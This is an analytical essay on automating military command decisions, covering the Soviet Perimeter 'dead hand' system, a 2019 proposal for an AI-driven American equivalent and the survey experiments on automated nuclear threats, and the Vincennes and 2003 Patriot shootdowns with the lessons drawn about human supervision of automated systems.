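Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev onwards feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, as Hoffman recounts in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*. The fear was reasonable. Blair (2014) wrote that during the Cold War either side could easily have killed the other's leaders or cut them off from their forces, and that both governments kept this weakness secret.

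General Varfolomei Korobushin had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the Soviet land-based missiles. He told American interviewers in 1992 that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he had firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. His interview appears in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support his account, showing that senior figures in intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that NATO would use its 1983 exercises as cover for a first strike.

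In December 1983, the United States installed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between first radar detection and impact, according to Thompson's Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).

Planners also had some reason to wonder how a leader would behave in those minutes. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1972 command exercise in which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. When officers asked him to push a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

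### From a fully automatic design to a duty crew

The best-known witness to Perimeter is Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped build it and spent 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff, the military's central command. He told Thompson that before 1985 Soviet designers produced several systems that could launch a counterattack with no human involvement, but that the high command rejected them all. The journalist David Hoffman likewise told Daily Kos (2009) that the Soviets planned full automation and then chose to keep people in the system as a safeguard.

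Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, confirmed part of this. He told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed a trigger that used seismic, light and radiation sensors and would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or could not communicate. His director and a Communist Party secretary approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. According to Surikov, the trigger "was never realized".

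In the version with a crew, as Thompson describes it, a launch would happen in five steps:

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it lies semi-dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil.
3. If it finds such signs, it checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works. If one does, and no further signs of attack appear for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone is still alive who can order a response.
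4. If the links are dead, the system gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. This might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos and broadcast coded launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff normally holds the codes that unlock the missiles, so lower-ranking officers cannot launch them without permission. Its activation message contains part of these codes, which lets the rest of the system assemble a valid order. The command rockets then fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, and the missiles below fire without any action by their crews.

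Perimeter would therefore have kept a human in the loop only for the final decision to launch. Machines would have determined whether an attack had taken place and whether the leadership had survived, and they would have carried out the launch. McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk, has argued that Moscow automated because it did not trust its people to fire. The system bypassed the missile crews, which fits that view, but the participants mostly spoke of the danger that a strike would kill the leadership. Leaving the final decision to whichever officer was in the bunker would also have been a risk for a government that distrusted its officers.

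The Soviet military tested the system on 13 November 1984. Blair's account of the test draws on interviews with Russians who designed and ran the system, and on details that American officials corroborated. He reports that the General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile, which took off for a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both missiles, 40 minutes apart, and saw what looked like an unremarkable test. The exercise showed that the order could travel the whole route, but revealed much less about whether the sensors could recognise a war.

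### The American counterpart

The United States had command rockets too. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System used missiles that carried a radio transmitter to broadcast the launch code if an attack had destroyed other links. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that somebody still had to decide to use it. Thompson writes that the country also had seismic and radiation sensors, but never connected everything into one retaliatory system because it feared accidents. Instead, it relied on Looking Glass aircraft, which carried crews who could order a launch and stayed in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990.

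Blair thought the difference was smaller than it looked. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions were much the same, but it checked them automatically before giving the Soviet officer his authority, while an American officer had to judge for himself whether they had been met.

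### How automatic was it, and does it still exist?

Former officials disagree about whether anybody had to approve the launch of the command rockets. Korobushin and Surikov spoke directly to Hines and colleagues. Burr and Savranskaya summarise the testimony of General Andrian Danilevich, who advised Akhromeev on doctrine. *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010) summarises the testimony of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Party's Central Committee on defence industry.

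| Witness | What fires the command rockets once the leaders are dead |
|---|---|
| Korobushin | Sensors, with "no need for anyone to push a button"; leaders switch the system on only in a crisis |
| Kataev | Sensors, once the leaders have removed a block; the centre can also fire the rockets itself |
| Surikov | He designed a sensor trigger, but Akhromeev rejected it |
| Danilevich | The Soviets explored automatic triggers but stopped work on them as "too dangerous and unreliable" |
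| Yarynich | The crew in the bunker, who may also refuse |

Surikov named Korobushin as the adviser who persuaded Akhromeev to reject the automatic trigger, yet Korobushin insisted that one existed. Korobushin may have been describing the sensors and rockets and leaving out the people between them. Yarynich's version fits most of the testimony, since it includes both the rockets and sensors that everyone mentions and the rejection of full automation. But it depends on what one builder chose to tell foreigners about a secret system. Hoffman (2012) wrote after Yarynich's death that he took personal risks to speak so openly, which makes his account more credible, but Thompson also noticed his pride in the machine.

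Blair's account became less stark. In October 1993 he wrote that the system would launch thousands of warheads "automatically", and that a small team needed to be present only for "certain mechanical procedures". Those procedures might have included a real choice or only turning a key on instruction. Press reports, such as one in The Independent, emphasized the automatic sensors. By 2009, Thompson had interviewed both Blair and Yarynich, and in his article the crew has a real decision to make. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) remarked that even Thompson's title might cause more alarm than the design justified.

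There is less evidence about the system's condition today. Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russians were spending lavishly to keep it on alert. Thompson told ABC News that it was "still in place" but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*), though he admitted in his own article that nobody in the United States had current information. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s and described Perimeter as working and improved. Yesin was well placed to know, but Russia gains if its enemies believe him. Some version of Perimeter probably survives, but how automated it is now is unknown.

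### Did it let leaders wait?

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain the Soviets themselves. A leader who saw an ambiguous warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, instead of launching at once to avoid the risk of never being able to retaliate. If the radar had picked up a flock of geese, nothing would explode and the system would stand down. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" by assuring them that revenge would come anyway.

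A simple calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a leader thinks losing the ability to retaliate would be just as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Let *r* be the chance that his forces could still retaliate after an attack had killed him. If he waits during a real attack, he loses the ability to retaliate with probability 1 − *r*, whereas if he launches on a false alarm, he starts a war by mistake. Launching is better only when the odds of a real attack are higher than 1/(1 − *r*) to 1.

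If *r* is 10%, he would launch at odds of about 1.1 to 1, barely better than even. If Perimeter raises *r* to 95%, he needs odds of 20 to 1. A single alarm from a very good sensor during a severe crisis might give odds of about 10 to 1, as in the earlier example of false warnings, so this leader would launch without Perimeter and wait with it. Most leaders would presumably consider a mistaken war the worse outcome and demand higher odds in both cases, but a reliable means of retaliation would still give them more reason to wait.

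This depends on the leader believing that *r* is high, and Surikov's testimony casts doubt on that. He told Hines and colleagues that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their communications, launch systems or missiles to survive an attack and respond effectively. He said the basic Soviet plan was therefore to strike first if war seemed certain. Korobushin denied any intention to start a nuclear war, but said his main objective had been to launch as soon as Soviet sensors detected American missiles. Satellites would detect them about 30 minutes before impact, and radars would confirm their path about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so the leaders could spend over ten minutes deciding and still fire in time. The Soviet Union therefore funded the ability to launch on warning as well as Perimeter, which was a means of avoiding such a launch.

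Pavel Podvig gives the waiting argument more support on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). He argues that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, could not rely on two types of sensor to check each other, so it had to design its command system without assuming that leaders could decide before the first warheads landed. If he is right, the Soviet Union needed a way to retaliate after an attack, and Perimeter was part of a broader plan.

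Perimeter's timing weakens the claim that it kept the peace, because it entered service in 1985, after Petrov's alarm and the NATO exercises of 1983. Yarynich believed it had worked well as a restraint during the hottest days of the Cold War, but nobody has described an occasion on which a Soviet leader switched it on and waited.

**False readings.** Perimeter's sensors had to detect nearby nuclear explosions, which are far easier to confirm than the launches on another continent that Petrov's satellites watched for. An earthquake might shake the seismic sensors and cut a cable, but it would not produce radiation. Asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was off except in a crisis. That reduces the number of days on which an error could matter, but the system would still be on during the most dangerous ones. In a crisis, conventional bombing or sabotage might cut the links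 to Moscow, and an accident at a Soviet base could then cause a nuclear explosion. The crew could not tell from the sensors who had caused it. Blair wrote that the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly increased in a nuclear crisis.

**Secrecy.** The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and neither had the Soviet Union's own chief arms negotiator. One reason for the secrecy was fear that the Americans would learn how to disable the system. Secrecy did not weaken the argument that Perimeter encouraged restraint, since only Soviet leaders needed to know that they could wait. But it meant that Perimeter could not deter an American attack. The Soviet doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) has the same flaw, because a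 rogue American general sends his bombers before the machine is announced. An American president might have struck Moscow in the belief that killing the leaders would prevent retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin write that Washington did learn of Perimeter and signalled that it would not target the leadership directly. They do not say when, and their account is hard to reconcile with Shultz's.

Yarynich answered worries about malfunction by pointing to the crew in the bunker, who "can" launch but do not have to. Thompson objected that such an officer would be alone underground, surrounded by evidence that an enemy had destroyed his country, with a checklist he had trained to follow. When Thompson asked what he would do, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

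The officer would have formal control, but less effective control than Petrov had. Petrov could consult colleagues and wait for radar data. Perimeter would give its officer the decision only after his links to the General Staff had failed, when he would have lost his best means of checking whether an attack was real. He might have more time than Petrov did, and he might refuse to launch out of horror at the pointlessness of revenge, but he would be poorly placed to catch a mistaken reading.

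### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American system in 2019 because the time for a decision was shrinking. They wrote that new Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons and hard-to-detect cruise missiles might leave a president six minutes at most. They considered three other remedies and found serious drawbacks in each. The United States could make its forces and command posts sturdy enough to absorb a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or place its own missiles close enough to its enemies to put them under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control.

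Their fourth option was the AI-based system, with responses the president had approved beforehand. They acknowledged that AI had often failed and that nuclear war has no practice games to learn from. They wrote that they mainly wanted Washington to face the loss of time to respond, and that choosing this option mattered less to them.

Despite the nickname, the American system would have acted earlier than Perimeter, which waited until weapons had exploded. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the American system would choose a response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". It would therefore act while weapons were still on their way, on the kind of evidence that had produced the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and would lack the feature that Yarynich and Zheleznyakov considered Perimeter's chief virtue.

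The proposal drew quick criticism. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described it as giving AI control over the launch button. Luke O'Brien, an American weapons analyst, gave the fullest reply in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), arguing that the threat had changed much less than Lowther and McGiffin believed. Over long distances, a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so a president would have more warning, although the target would be harder to predict. Russia's new nuclear torpedo could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and submarines had for decades been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington.

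His point about gliders and Singer's claim that they leave leaders less time can both be right, despite their apparent conflict, because a satellite can detect the heat of the launch at once even if radar detects the glider late. A president who insisted on confirmation from both satellite and radar would get it later for a glider than for an older missile.

O'Brien's more important objection was that the system's data could be false or missing. Before a war, an enemy has every reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy the sensors and the networks that connect them. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the success of computers at the board game Go, but O'Brien replied that Go players always know where the pieces are. A system cautious enough to cope with missing data might also take as long as a person to decide, which would defeat its purpose.

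O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, backup communications and an aircraft for the president that could refuel in flight. He also suggested giving submarine captains a letter of last resort, a sealed instruction that a leader writes in case the government is destroyed. Such a letter also fixes a decision in advance, but it leaves a human captain to judge whether the government has been destroyed. These remedies work well against decapitation, but they do less to protect land-based missiles, which an attack could still destroy while the president was safely in the air.

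### Does automation make a threat credible?

Automation may also make a nuclear threat easier to believe. A government that threatens nuclear war against another nuclear power is threatening its own destruction, so its enemy may doubt the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to two mountaineers on one rope. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where both might slip. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that the usual ways of raising this risk, such as public threats or delegating authority to field commanders, still leave a person who must choose to fire. A computer given that decision would fire regardless of the consequences unless somebody had programmed it otherwise.

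Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In the first version, he did not mention nuclear weapons, while in the second he threatened to respond by immediately firing at least one at targets in Britain and other European countries. Some participants read that the decision would remain with Putin, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated case they also confirmed that the system was on.

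The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each explicit threat. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%.

People who read about the AI system put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of a launch by mistake 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20%, compared with 11%). But automation did not significantly change how threatening they found Russia or how much they wanted Britain to spend on defence.

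The second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, removed the sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more believable, but this time its effect on willingness to cross the line was not statistically significant.

The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of Parliament, who each read all three versions:

| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, AI decides |
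|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of a launch by mistake | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable or more prone to accidents. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a machine controlled the response. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

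This evidence is modest. Among the MPs, only one of the three comparisons between automated and human threats was significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.04 on the full scale. If automation had no effect and the three comparisons were independent, at least one would still fall below 0.05 about 14% of the time. The result also partly conflicts with the theory that automation would change minds by making the threat more believable. The public results on belief are firmer, but the public would not be making the decision. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and strongly advises NATO countries against building such a system. It recommends that nuclear states strengthen their ability to retaliate, so that fear of decapitation gives them less reason to automate.

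The experiments also assured participants that the system existed and was on, but a real government would not have that confirmation. A state would be unlikely to show its enemy the software, for fear of revealing a weakness, and it would have a reason to bluff if automated threats worked. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that an enemy might back down without being certain, and that spies or intercepted messages could help it find out whether the system was real. Perimeter's history suggests that this could be hard. American intelligence watched its rockets fly in 1984 without recognising the system, and after the Cold War the men who had worked on it still gave conflicting accounts of whether a person had to approve the launch.

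## Air defence errors by the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

As far as anyone knows, no leader has ever relied on Perimeter in a war, so arguments about it are based on designs and interviews. Air-defence systems automate some of the same work, such as deciding whether an object on a radar is an attack, and crews have used them in combat for decades. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes believed an airliner was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's computers correctly tracked it climbing. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot system misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles, and its crews accepted the identification.

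### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

In the summer of 1988, Iran and Iraq were still at war and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the USS Stark, and the navy had since told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The cruiser Vincennes, whose crew had never been in combat, carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar, computers and missiles so that a ship can follow many targets at once.

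Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the navy's investigation, and his report appears with his superiors' comments in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship went after them and entered Iranian waters during the fight. Four minutes after the ship opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used, bound for Dubai with 290 people aboard. Its normal route ran almost over the ship.

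The captain, Will Rogers, was busy with the boats. One of his two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew worked the sensors and weapons. He learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. His crew repeatedly warned the aircraft on two emergency frequencies, but the pilots were occupied with take-off and air traffic control and probably weren't listening. Seven minutes after take-off, Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner eight nautical miles away, killing everyone aboard.

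### What Aegis showed and what the crew believed

Engineers later recovered the ship's data tapes, which show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, although several of the crew remembered its flight very differently.

| Distance from the Vincennes | Altitude in the Aegis data | What operators remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | One remembered 12,000 feet, the highest he saw |
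| 20 nautical miles | About 10,000 feet | Two remembered it descending |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | One remembered 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, as the missiles left | 12,950 feet | Four gave figures between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |

Some of these memories may have formed after the shootdown. One supervisor's figure of 7,800 feet matched the aircraft's height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. But Rogers did hear reports of a descent before he fired. They came mainly from a petty officer whose own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. He called out updates on the ship's internal circuit whenever there was a gap in the talk, and was eventually shouting.

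The crew also misidentified the aircraft. Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, as part of a system called *identification friend or foe* (IFF). The airliner used only Mode III, a type of code available to all aircraft, and the main Aegis system recorded only Mode III replies from it. But an operator with a separate control unit briefly saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. A colleague then labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the large screens.

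Fogarty traced the stray code to the way the control unit worked. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved across his screen, but the area from which his unit accepted replies stayed over the airport until he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so his unit may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

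The ship's equipment contributed to the crew's errors. The radar and the main computers tracked the airliner correctly, but another part of the equipment made it easy to assign one aircraft's identification code to another. The large screens in front of Rogers also couldn't show altitude in real time. Somebody had to read a number on a smaller display to learn that the aircraft was climbing, and Rogers usually left that to his operators.

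### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. Drawing on their advice, he suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit the event they expect. The crew had many reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July. An Iranian patrol aircraft to the west seemed well placed to guide an attacker. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes later than any flight on the commercial schedule.

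As with a nuclear warning in a crisis, this expectation made weak evidence more convincing. During the gun battle, most people in the room accepted a single Mode II reading that never recurred as proof of the aircraft's identity, though in quiet waters it might have prompted a second query.

Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation for the reports of a descent. The petty officer may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and others may have heard it as altitude. Or he may have confused the two numbers himself. The evidence does not show which happened.

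The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without looking at the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", by which he meant colleagues he had found reliable. Another officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else questioned whether it was an F-14.

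About 18 miles away, the crew of the frigate Sides was watching the same aircraft. Some of them identified it as an Iranian passenger flight, and their captain decided it was no threat. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet, would not pass close to his ship and was not emitting military radar signals. He also noted that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. His crew had an easier task, because they were not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at them. Still, the comparison suggests that it was possible to reach the right answer from the available data.

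### Whether the correct altitude would have mattered

The senior officers who reviewed the case agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably given what he knew, but disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

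Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that unlikely. Rogers had heard about the descent only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked from nine miles away. Crowe also argued that the F-14 label changed little, since the crew had already classified the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". Ships had standing instructions to treat every aircraft coming out of Iran this way.

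Crowe had an interest in defending his service, but he was right about the importance of that starting assumption. It meant that Rogers could treat the aircraft as a fighter unless he had proof that it was not. A steady climb would have been modest evidence that it was an airliner. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, but held off because he had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He was apparently still open to evidence that it was not attacking, so Fogarty's "might" seems fair.

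The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew in August but faulted the air-warfare officer for not checking the information he passed on. A memo in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) withdrew the one administrative censure that Crist had reported. Crist ordered a correction to the instructions on aircraft from Iran. Crowe recommended that designers find a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

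### Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In *semi-automatic mode*, its computer tracks and classifies targets, but the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it, so a human is in the loop. In *automatic mode*, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the army came to use the automatic mode. An engineer told him that the rules for automatic firing came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept great risks because it would fire only during a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes,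 where there are many aircraft and objects are much harder to identify.

Hawley's early studies found that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, unable to reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The army originally instructed crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for an operator to manage each step. According to Hawley, the army was overconfident in Patriot after that war and began to trust the automatic mode without good reason. He wrote a paper warning about this in 1992, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

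### A British Tornado, 23 March 2003

Early in the 2003 Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at about 2:48 a.m. local time, after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the Tornado as an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at it. The crew queried the target's IFF (identification friend or foe) system, received no reply and fired in self-defence, killing the two men aboard.

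The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the several causes identified by the British inquiry. One was that the Patriot computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. Criteria limited to the weapons Iraq was known to have might have excluded it.

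A working IFF reply would have prevented the launch. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know it wasn't replying. The battery had also failed to load the codes for Mode 1, a simple, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft were using. Those codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder, but the inquiry judged that their absence made the accident more likely.

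The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had taught them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

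FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to watch. Their unit had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, which probably strengthened their trust in the system. The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the operators had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules.

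### An American F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a human decision before any launch by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could then stay in automatic mode without being able to fire, but returning a launcher to ready status could set off an immediate launch.

In April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. He either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

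The interceptor carried its own seeker, which searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). An army board recommended reprimanding the headquarters officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and doubted that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

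Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes how another American pilot bombed a Patriot radar that was tracking his aircraft.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It found that the encrypted IFF signal, Mode IV, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. The military's air-defence systems also shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board judged Patriot's largely automatic procedures a poor match for this war. They suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

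Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or only about one for every 20,000 sorties. But they engaged just nine real missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. That share was high because real attacks were rare, as with nuclear warnings. With the same software, it would have been much lower in a war with thousands of enemy missiles and few friendly flights.

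### Why supervisors lose the skill to intervene

In 2004, the general in charge of the army's air-defence centre asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley heard the question and then studied the shootdowns for the army. He concluded that people are very poor at supervising a machine that is almost always right. Their attention drifts during long quiet periods, and when something goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening before they can act, but a Patriot crew may have only a minute.

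Operators learn to judge targets through practice, so their skill declines over time when the computer takes over that work. Yet they need to understand the system more deeply than before, because the cases left to them are the ones its rules handle badly. After 1991, the army instead used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

More training of the same kind would not have solved this, because much of it was what the army's own board called "rote drills". Crews learned to follow set procedures, and the army treated success at this as proof that they were ready. Hawley argues that such training makes operators brittle in the same way as the software. They handle expected situations well, but operators and software may fail together in one that nobody planned for. Simulators help only if they present hard and unfamiliar cases, which are difficult to design. He wants crews to face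 such cases regularly and learn from experience when to trust the system.

Hawley had warned about the automatic mode for years, so he had reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. His account is a personal history, not a controlled test of automation bias. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board separately found that crews had learned to trust the system, and a specialist on the army's investigation told Hawley that he had predicted everything in his 1992 paper. Lost skill probably explains the Tornado shootdown less well than it explains the general pattern. Even an expert crew would have had no IFF reply, poor communications and one minute to decide, though it might have known to wait.

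A person had formal control in each case. Rogers turned a key, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, and the headquarters officer gave an order without realising that it would launch a missile. For about 20 years, Patriot had operated under a requirement for "positive human control", similar to one in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined this requirement, and that officials thought they had met it even when it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

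The Vincennes case shows that overruling machines more often would not be enough to prevent such errors. The crew had accurate data but acted on a colleague's false report. They thought the report came from the system, so they were not knowingly rejecting a machine's advice. Better supervision would have meant checking that report against the system's data, whereas the Patriot crews in 2003 needed to check the system itself against other evidence.

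### The case for automatic fire

Defenders of automatic fire argue that some attacks leave no time for a human to approve each shot. A ballistic missile arrives within minutes, and an enemy can fire many at once to overwhelm the defence. A crew that had to approve each interception would fall behind, and people would die as a result. Ships face the same problem. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf on the grounds that Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles could arrive within seconds of launch.

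Hawley accepts much of this, despite his criticisms. He considers a high level of automation clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, and warns that operators who distrust the system too much can also cause a disaster. Patriot's record in 2003 supports the defenders too. The Defense Science Board called the missile defence "a substantial success", counting eight successes and one probable success against the nine Iraqi missiles, none of which caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. Nobody can say how many people those missiles would have killed, but it could easily have been more than the three airmen who died in the shootdowns.

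After the F/A-18 was lost, the air force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even to defend themselves. The rule prevented further mistakes, but getting permission would often have taken longer than a ballistic missile's flight. Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that by luck Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

Using automatic mode only against missiles and requiring a human decision for aircraft would help, but it depends on the computer's ability to tell the two apart, which failed in these cases. This compromise would not have saved the F/A-18, because the batteries involved were in a mode meant for missiles, and it might not have saved the Tornado, which the computer had classified as a missile. It works best alongside a separate check, such as reliable IFF or data from another radar, and in places where few friendly aircraft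 fly.

### What changed in Patriot

According to Hawley, the most important change was that the army accepted that the system could be wrong. The army added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch, included cases like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classification of a target. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the air force still had the authority to approve Patriot launches. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits show a warning for every kind of IFF failure.

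The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, concluded after tests in 2004 and 2005 that evaluating a whole Patriot battalion required simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, a condition that had mattered greatly in Iraq.

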